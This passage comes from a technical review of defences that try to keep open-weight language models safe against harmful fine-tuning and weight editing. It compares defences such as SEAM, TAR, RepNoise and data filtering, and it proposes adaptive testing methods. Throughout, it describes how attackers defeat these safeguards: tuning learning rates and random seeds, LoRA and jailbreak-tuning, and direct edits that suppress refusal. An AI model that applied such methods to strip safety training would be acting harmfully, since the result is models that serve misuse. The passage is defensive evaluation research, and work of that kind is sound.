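At the two highest rates, the model self-destructs and writes strings of disconnected words. At the lower rates, it keeps much of its ability and still refuses in the answers that Wang and colleagues print. SEAM is therefore partly an anchoring defence. An attacker would look for settings in between that are strong enough to remove the refusals but too weak to trigger the collapse.

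Such settings seem to exist on other models. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when harmfulness exceeds 10 and capability exceeds 30. One attack on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended with SEAM ended with harmfulness at 17.5 and capability at 40.4, and one on the eight-billion version ended at 12.6 and 35.5. Both attacks succeeded by that standard, although harmfulness was still far below the undefended models' 77 or 78.

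In another test, the attacker also trained on ordinary data to try to protect the model's abilities. As the weight on ordinary data increased, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 while capability stayed between about 43 and 45. Heavier weights were not tested, so it is unclear where the rise would stop.

### The cost to honest customers

A trap could also damage the models that honest customers fine-tune, but CTRAP and SEAM both perform well in this respect. The table shows percent accuracy after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks, averaged over three models for CTRAP and measured on Llama-2-7b alone for SEAM.

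| Task | No CTRAP | CTRAP | No SEAM | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 93.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| News topics | 85.6 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics | 40.7 | 40.7 | 18.8 | 17.3 |

Some losses don't show in the averages. On Qwen2-7B, CTRAP lowered the mathematics score from 60.5% to 57.5%. SEAM lowered Llama-2-7b's general capability score by less than one point before any fine-tuning, but it lowered the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model's score by more than six (from 61.5 to 55.2). Any loss from SDD is harder to judge, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the protected model on ordinary data.

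A careless customer whose data includes a few harmful examples could also trigger the loss of capability meant for attackers. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary data, SEAM kept capability at 50.8 even when 20% of the data was harmful, and kept harmfulness at 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Fine-tuning on harmless requests that only sound dangerous did no damage either. Training a moderation tool on thousands of hateful messages would be a harder test.

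### Removing the knowledge before release

A provider can also filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data. This removes one kind of knowledge from the start, whereas self-destruction removes all of the model's abilities once an attack begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that filtering may leave little for an attacker to recover, because models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining.

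The main test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers compiled a list of terms from scientific papers related to biological threats. They either removed any document containing at least two of the terms or sent it to a small classifier for a further check. The strictest version removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

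O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still scored poorly on questions that stand in for dangerous biology after up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful topics.

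O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a very large amount" of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the data to be the obstacle. The collection of papers they used, with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and text with genuinely dangerous detail might be even harder to obtain.

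Filtering pretraining data is a strong commitment because it is hard to reverse. A provider can drop a filter on uploads overnight, but restoring the missing knowledge requires training the model further or starting again. The provider also has to choose which topics to filter before it knows what attackers will want. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. An attacker can still teach the model that capability, and the 2026 follow-ups disagree about how hard that is.

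Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that the amount of information removed from a model does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. Two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds. They converted O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model to a different set of weights that gives the same answers, then trained it on questions about the missing topic. After 293 updates, it answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form and 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

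They conclude that the apparent resistance was an artifact of how the model was written down, but their results on new questions support a milder conclusion. On those questions, the filtered model rose from 45.3% to 54.0%, while the unfiltered one reached 60.0%, so more than half of the gap closed. The experiment was also much shorter than the original attack and used only three runs per setting. Still, it shows that some of the measured resistance depended on the attacker keeping the weights in the form the provider published.

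*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to strengthen filtering by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary updates, the method makes one update that worsens the model's predictions on those documents. In a test with medicine as the unwanted topic, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a model with one billion weights match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest, and the method reduced general performance only slightly.

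Both numbers are very small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. Neither number is comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, because predicting medical prose is a different test from answering expert questions, and performance on it is probably easier to recover.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that even a small increase in a good classifier's error rate makes filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more of the knowledge the provider wants to keep. Filtering may work better on larger models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on such proteins more in larger models, and did not hurt performance on other proteins.

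### What filtering cannot stop

A model can use information that it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

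Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful text were not consistently harder to attack. They suspect filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

Filtering makes payoffs harder to measure. After an attack, a filtered model may comply with every harmful request and keep a perfect score on general knowledge, yet give wrong answers on the filtered topic. An attack success rate that counts compliance would record a complete success, and a capability floor based on MMLU would not correct the error. When an attacker wants a particular skill, the floor has to measure that skill.

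### When does a lower payoff deter?

An attacker compares everything on offer, so lowering the payoff of one attack helps only as far as the next-best option is worse. Suppose an attacker has the following choices, with invented values for the help obtained, minus costs:

| Option | Without a trap | With a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune this model in the usual way | 65 | −5 |
| Use gentler training that avoids the collapse | 30 | 30 |
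| Fine-tune another company's open model | 55 | 55 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

The trap makes the usual attack worth 70 points less, but the attacker can switch to the other company's model and lose only 10. The provider has kept its own model from being misused, but the public is hardly safer. If no comparable model existed, the attacker would use gentler training and get 30 points. The attacker gives up only when every option is worth less than zero. A trap is therefore most valuable to the provider of the most capable open model, and its value falls as competitors catch up.

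The gentler option is plausible for all three traps. Tests by SEAM's own developers did not fully rule it out, and Zloczower and colleagues found that CTRAP and SDD models became more harmful under longer training, sometimes with little loss of capability. Some attacks need no training, and one of these worked on 98% of requests against SEAM.

Collapse is also a mild punishment for an attacker with open weights, who can start again from the original download. The attacker doesn't need to repair the collapsed model, which Wang and colleagues tried to do with 10,000 examples and 50 passes over them without raising its capability above 25.8. A failed attempt loses the attacker one training run. If a run subtracts 5 points from the attacker's payoff and a working attack adds 60, another attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one in twelve. In a fine-tuning service, the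 attacker pays a fee for each attempt and may draw the provider's attention, so collapse should deter more there.

Filtering makes the attack harder, mainly because the attacker has to obtain the data. This may not last, since a single attacker who shares a good dataset removes most of the difficulty for everyone who comes later. Filtering also hinders only attackers who need the missing knowledge, which excludes those who want scam messages or hateful text.

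Attackers who do need the information can supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information could read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about facts that are easy to find and understand. It is weaker for an attacker who has the papers but can't follow them, because a filtered model can still explain difficult text.

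## Why do defences that pass a fixed test fail against other attacks?

A fixed test uses one harmful dataset and one training recipe, chosen without regard to the defence. It measures the result of a single action by the follower, while the provider needs to know the result of the best one. If an attack a₀ leaves the model above the capability floor, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta,a_0)\ \le\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}\,:\;U(\theta,a)\,\ge\,\tau}\ \mathrm{ASR}(\theta,a)$$

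The right side is the capability-constrained attack success rate. A high result in a fixed test proves that a defence fails, but a low result gives only a lower bound on the harm. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* about tests in which evaluators only prompt a model and read its answers. They prefer to tamper with the model as well, which adds a safety margin, as engineers do when they design buildings to bear several times the expected load.

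Lower bounds aren't enough to rank defences either. In the invented example with three defences, A looked best on the benchmark attack but did worse than B against longer training. The bound also tends to become looser as developers adjust a defence to pass a particular test, because this will probably improve its result on that test more than its resistance to other attacks.

A fixed test can still support a narrow claim. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) mention a rating for safes, certifying that they can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. But they found that even small changes within the claimed limits could reverse the result for two well-known defences.

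### Rerunning the tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues studied the RepNoise and TAR models released by their developers. The RepNoise model, based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, was meant to keep refusing harmful questions. The TAR model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was meant to lack knowledge useful for biological weapons. All the attacks used fine-tuning, which both defences were claimed to resist.

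RepNoise's developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so the attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues first added randomness by shuffling the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. The published results were within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine but only one possible outcome.

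TAR had the same weakness. Before any attack, the model answered about 25% of the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly, no better than guessing. Its developers had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each of these attacks five times, the best run of each exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the original Llama model.

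An attacker with open weights needs only one successful run. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%. The average over several runs measures only how well an attacker can expect to do in a single attempt.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library from Hugging Face, keeping the main settings the same. RepNoise then gave no more protection than the ordinary Llama model, and the attacks on TAR became more reliable. A real attacker would probably have used the Hugging Face library from the start.

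The learning-rate schedule explains part of TAR's resistance. In the attacks that sometimes failed, the first few updates were extremely large and the loss shot up, which may have damaged the model. With a schedule that began more gently and later reduced the learning rate, most of this jump disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. The finished model therefore seems to have relied on an early spike in the loss, although TAR's developers had chosen their training objective partly to avoid that kind of defence.

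Changing the data cast doubt on what the defences had removed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on text that its developers had wanted it to remember, with no weapons-related material. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions still largely recovered. For RepNoise, 100 entirely harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Data of this kind can't teach a model the missing knowledge, so the model must have kept it. (Harmless text did not have this effect on the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues.)

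The last change involved no attack. Qi and colleagues tested the first released version of TAR with the questions in Llama's usual chat format, and read the whole answer instead of just checking which of the four answer letters the model rated most likely. Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. TAR's developers then released a second version without this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

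Qi and colleagues also measured other abilities of the second version. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

A provider that checked only MMLU would have seen a moderate loss and missed the near-total loss of mathematical ability. The last row shows that the protected model also answered general harmful requests more often than the original did. TAR's training on biology may have partly erased the model's ordinary refusal training.

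Even when a test includes many attacks, the average result can hide a failure. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined used 28 attacks, 20 of which trained on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and TAR's developers themselves reported that those two largely broke the defence, but they made up only 7% of the average. A Bayesian Stackelberg game also averages over attackers, but its weights are supposed to reflect how common each type of attacker is. The weights in TAR's average reflected only how many variants the developers ran, and an attacker who had read the paper would have used LoRA.

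Qi and colleagues tested only two defences, and they accept that both may raise an attacker's costs in some cases.

### Training for longer

In a larger experiment that changed the attack much less, Zloczower and colleagues took six defences and continued the same harmful fine-tuning to see how long each would last. Four were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. The fifth, VAA, gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful training. The sixth, SAM-unlearning, searches for weights that stay resistant after small changes.

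They applied each defence to four models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They attacked every protected model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. Each attack used LoRA to train the model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. They saved the model at 21 points during each run and had it answer 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful purpose.

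Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. In most of them it rose during the first pass over the data, as it did in the unprotected models, so the defences did not delay the attack much. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so the count alone does not show that the defences failed badly in every run. Comparing the protected models with an unprotected one after the same attack is more informative. After three passes at the highest learning rate, the six protected Llama-3.1 models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, only slightly below the unprotected model's 0.528.

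Other combinations held up better, but some lost much of their general capability. The table shows results at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average share of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
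| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine gave the attacker a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, but the attacked Zephyr model kept most of its ability. The ability of the Qwen3 model defended with VAA did fall to near the level of guessing, so an attacker might have little use for the final version. But its harmfulness had reached 0.363 earlier in the run, and an attacker can save the model at any point and keep the best version.

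VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the provider would lose a lot of capability, since the protected model started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. Some of the low harmfulness may come from that loss, because the harmfulness score depends partly on how useful an answer is, and a weaker model gives less useful answers.

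Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run, one harmful dataset and one training objective. They trained the defences themselves and chose the settings for four of them partly using the same capability questions that they later reported. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove knowledge, so they had to adapt it to protect refusals. They did not test defences that mainly try to erase harmful information, such as RepNoise. They also cannot say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a fourth or tenth pass.

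The first version of the paper, *One Step to the Side*, made the stronger claim that an attack designed with the defences in mind broke every type of defence mechanism. The current version tests only longer training, so it is evidence about an attacker who ignores the defence and keeps training. An attacker who studied the defence first could do at least as well, since longer training would still be an option.

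### Why a defence may only delay the attacker

A simple calculation shows how a defence can pass a short test and then fail soon afterwards. Take the bowl-shaped (quadratic) harmful loss from the earlier one-weight example, but let each training step remove 10% of the remaining distance to the lowest point. If the attacker starts at distance d₀, the distance after t steps is 0.9ᵗd₀. To get within a distance r of the lowest point, the attacker needs

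$$t=\frac{\ln(d_0/r)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

A defence that moves the starting point ten times farther away adds ln 10 / ln(1/0.9), or about 22, steps to the attack. This increase is the same whether the original attack took 10 steps or 10,000. Moving the start a hundred times farther away adds about 44 steps, and moving it a thousand times farther adds about 66.

Suppose an attack succeeds once the distance is below 0.1. The attacker needs 22 steps if the unprotected model starts at distance 1, and 44 if the protected model starts at distance 10. After a fixed test of 30 steps, the unprotected model is at 0.04 and the protected one is at 0.42. The defence therefore looks completely successful, even though the attack would succeed with 14 more steps.

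A provider gains more by making each step less effective. If a step removed only 1% of the distance, the same tenfold reduction would take about 229 steps instead of 22. In a one-dimensional bowl, the attacker could cancel this by raising the learning rate. With many weights, the bowl can be steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because larger steps would overshoot and make training diverge. Progress in the shallow directions determines how long the attack takes.

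Real models differ from the bowl in ways that can help either side. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, discuss a standard result for smooth losses that curve upward but may be nearly flat near the bottom. For the fastest training method that uses only gradients, a sufficient number of steps k is given by

$$k\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}\;-\;1$$

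Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the harmful optimum, ε is the excess loss that the attacker will accept, and L is an upper bound on the curvature. The bound on steps grows in proportion to the distance between the starting point and the optimum, so the attacker could need ten times as many steps from a start ten times farther away. The 22 extra steps depend on the bowl shape.

But a provider may not be able to move the model's starting point very far. Rosati and colleagues point out that pre-trained models already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and that methods designed to increase the distance have worked poorly. Henderson and colleagues hoped to place the model where the attacker's training gets stuck, but research on large networks suggests that such traps are rare, and finding them is computationally intractable. Random variation in training can also move the model out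 of one.

Rosati and colleagues measured the delay by training protected and unprotected versions of Llama-3.1-8B until they answered more than 60% of the questions on hazardous biology correctly. They stopped any run that had not reached this score after about 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs.

| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
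| 1 | 93 | not within 510 | not within 510 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 30 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

A provider that tested only the lowest learning rate would conclude that both defences hold for hundreds of steps. At five times that rate, RepNoise lasts 40 steps. TAR delays the attack by a factor of three to seven at the higher rates, but this adds at most about a hundred steps. The unprotected model also has a head start, because it already answers 48% of the questions correctly, compared with around 30% for the protected models.

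The strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues took 126 steps at the highest learning rate, whereas in its developers' own tests it still scored poorly after 10,000. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different settings and may have used different training data, but the gap is large enough to make the earlier figure look less reliable.

Rosati and colleagues then built SpecDef, a defence based on curvature. It makes the loss far steeper in a few directions while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. In their experiments, a strong enough version made ordinary fine-tuning diverge at every learning rate they tried. It also makes an honest customer's fine-tuning diverge, so it fails the trainability condition.

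They also proved that an attacker who knows about this defence can undo it. The defence makes M, the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input, very large. An attacker can reduce this factor to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as big without changing what it computes. So the provider has to square M to make the attacker double k. On a model with 360 million weights, SpecDef at strengths of 100,000, one million and ten million forced the attacker to enlarge the protected model about 4, 6 and 10 times. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

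The proof covers defences that slow down training, under fairly standard assumptions about the network. It does not apply to a model that lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues still think defences that slow training are useful against accidents and against attackers with little skill or computing power.

### Attackers who do not train at all

These results all concern an attacker who fine-tunes the model. An attacker with open weights has other options, and adding them to the set 𝒜 can't lower the attacker's best result and may raise it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two attacks that need no training. One edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. The other leaves the weights unchanged and interferes with the beginning of the model's answer.

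The direct edit was much more effective. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B before and after it, in percent.

| Harmful requests | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gives almost no protection on two of the three sets. This makes sense, because it prepares the model to collapse under harmful training and the attacker never does any. The edited SEAM model scored 61.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% before the edit, so it would pass most capability floors. (The 98% success rate against SEAM mentioned earlier comes from another experiment in the same paper, which used a different model to judge the answers.)

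TAR did better, but its figures are harder to trust. On HarmBench, the protected model answered 29% of harmful requests before any attack. A second table in the paper, which is supposed to cover the same attack as the 33% above, reports a success rate of 77% for TAR on HarmBench. TAR had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

These rates apply to a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked, so the attacker would have to look through many answers to find the harmful one. However, just ten versions, chosen in advance using other requests, achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

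Interfering with the start of the answer had only a modest effect on the large model, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6%. It worked better on some smaller models, such as a small Qwen model with SEAM, where the rate rose from 1% to 34%. Kuo and colleagues used a single generic version of this attack and did not try to improve it, so these numbers are also lower bounds.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, reports that similar attacks substantially increased harmful answers in tests on three open models, including a small Llama model with a self-destruction defence and a model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Both studies challenge the assumption that harmful behaviour has to come from further training. If the model already has the knowledge, an attacker only has to stop it from refusing, and fine-tuning is one way to do that.

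Kuo and colleagues propose a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), that follows the same logic as TAR. ART simulates the direct edit during the provider's training and teaches the model to stay safe after it. On a Gemma model with one billion weights, ART alone lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. It lowered the rate from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR.

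On the larger Llama model, ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, which succeeded on 76.8% of requests, compared with 76.6% without it. The combination with TAR resisted both attacks better than TAR alone did:

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | TAR | TAR with ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.6 | 50.4 | 43.0 |
| Direct edit | 99.0 | 83.0 | 67.0 |

A provider can therefore improve its defence somewhat against both kinds of attacker by adding the second to its simulation, but two thirds of harmful requests still succeed. Kuo and colleagues tested ART with the attacks they had already used, not with new ones designed to get around it. ART can also make a model less helpful to honest users. In one test, the Gemma model refused none of the harmless instructions before ART and 11% of them afterwards.

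## How should a defence be tested against attackers who adapt?

A sound test estimates the follower's best response. The evaluator plays the attacker, looks for the most harmful usable model that a given budget can produce from the protected weights, and reports how harmful it is:

$$\hat V(\theta,B)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B,\;s\le n\,:\;U(\theta,a,s)\,\ge\,\tau}\ \mathrm{ASR}(\theta,a,s)$$

Here B is the budget, 𝒜_B is the set of attacks that the evaluator tries within it, and s indexes the n random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the data. This is the capability-constrained attack success rate, with U and τ as before, but computed over a finite list of trials instead of every possible attack. Like the result of a fixed test, it is a lower bound, so the evaluator should try to raise it.

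### The procedure

1. Before testing, state which attacks are allowed and what the attacker can spend on examples, training steps, computing power and repeated attempts.
2. Search over the attack's settings separately for each protected model.
3. Repeat the best attacks with several seeds.
4. Measure harm and capability during each run and plot both against the budget.
5. Carry out the same search on an undefended copy of the model.
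6. Report the most harmful result above the capability floor.

The search for attack settings has to start from scratch for each defence because settings that work well on an ordinary model may fail on a protected one. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the lowest learning rate broke the ordinary Llama model but not the one protected by TAR, which broke at higher rates.

Plotting the results against the attacker's budget makes one test useful to providers who face different attackers. A fine-tuning service that caps training at 100 steps can read off the result at that point, while a company about to publish weights should look at the results for the largest budgets. Comparing the defended model with the undefended copy shows how much the defence adds. Without this comparison, an evaluator might credit the defence with a low harmfulness score that the undefended model would also have had,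 because it was too weak to give useful answers.

Much of the work on testing defences against adaptive attackers comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier go wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradients that standard attacks follow. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. They concluded that evaluators have to design attacks for each defence rather than rely on a standard set.

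### TamperBench

TamperBench, a framework built by Hossain and colleagues, applies most of this procedure to open-weight models. It includes nine attacks, six of which train the model on harmful examples. Two of the six use the examples unchanged, one with full-parameter updates and the other with LoRA, and a third translates them into French. The other three use jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful examples also contain wording meant to weaken refusals. Two more attacks fine-tune on harmless text from books, as a careless customer might. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of its weights.

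Each fine-tuning attack gets 40 trials on each model, and a program uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising settings for later ones. It varies the learning rate over a thousandfold range and the length of training from 16 to 1,024 steps, along with the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and the size of any LoRA matrices. A language model grades the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. The reported result comes from the most harmful model within the 10% limit on capability loss.

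Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. On every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 without breaking the capability limit. The table gives average scores for the six attacks that use harmful data.

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 0.82 |
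| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, changed style | 0.76 |

The attack at the top of the table was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, so a test that used it alone would have understated the worst case for the other seven. Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary runs. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, while the version with eight billion scored 0.83.

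Some small models looked more resistant than they were. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the largest averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often. The small model scored lower because its answers were less detailed and less convincing.

### How the defences did in TamperBench

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement Hossain and colleagues describe among the five. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and roughly 10% for guessing. Some of the loss came from badly formatted answers, but a grader that ignored formatting raised the score only to 24%.

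Because the capability limit depends on the protected model's own score, an attacked TAR model can pass with a score of about 16%. An attacker who needs a capable model would probably reject it, and most honest users would probably reject the protected model even before the attack.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or higher.

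A defence can also fail a test because the evaluators reimplemented it badly. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by trying to reproduce some of the developers' reported benefits. Their version of Booster, for example, cut harmfulness on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03 under a LoRA attack. They raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold because the published setting had little effect. They found no benefit from RSN-Tune, which trains only selected "safety neurons", even when they ran the developers' own code. CTRL's damage to MMLU-Pro scores may be due to its training data or settings, since plain fine-tuning on the same data lowered them just as much.

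Several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of Booster and a simplified TAR against the best attack within these limits, then searched for new attacks on the tuned versions. The tuned Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Under the full LoRA attack, every version still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82. Booster might therefore be worth using in a fine-tuning service that can enforce such limits, but it does little once the weights are public.

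The ranking of the defences is not very stable. Hossain and colleagues called Triplet a leading defence in an earlier version of their paper. Triplet, now called CRL, trains a model to represent harmful requests so similarly that it can't answer them in detail. In the current version of the paper, CRL averages 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model, although it does somewhat better than that model after harmless fine-tuning (0.26 compared with 0.35).

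Tramèr and colleagues advised designing new attacks around particular defences. TamperBench does not do this, but it adapts the settings of an attack to each model. The attack on internal representations, however, has fixed settings because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The benchmark's nine attacks leave out the direct edit that Kuo and colleagues used effectively against SEAM.

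Hossain and colleagues don't report rerunning the best settings with new random seeds. Taking the best of 40 trials captures some of the luck that a persistent attacker would have. It also favours models that happened to score well on the test questions, so evaluators should probably test the best model again on new questions.

### Thousands of steps or a few hundred

Weak tests probably explain much of the disagreement about how long defences last. Hossain and colleagues cite *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, in which Casper and colleagues compare developers' results with those of outside testers. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when outside testers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues write that safeguards added after pretraining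 have struggled to resist more than a few dozen steps.

These counts are not directly comparable, because the size of a step depends on the learning rate and the number of examples in it. Outside testers also have more reason than developers to look for settings that shorten the attack.

### The tamper resistance integral

TamperBench scores the model at the end of each run. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

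$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\;dt$$

Safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong after t steps, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral is the area under the curve of their product. (The published scores are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided the area by the length of the run, which gives the average of the product.)

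Measuring the whole run is useful because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Multiplying the safety and capability scores at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models, including these five:

| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
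|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training, scores only 0.005 better than the undefended Llama model. This difference means very little, because changing the batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, each test used only 100 questions, and the undefended model is a newer version of Llama than the defended ones.

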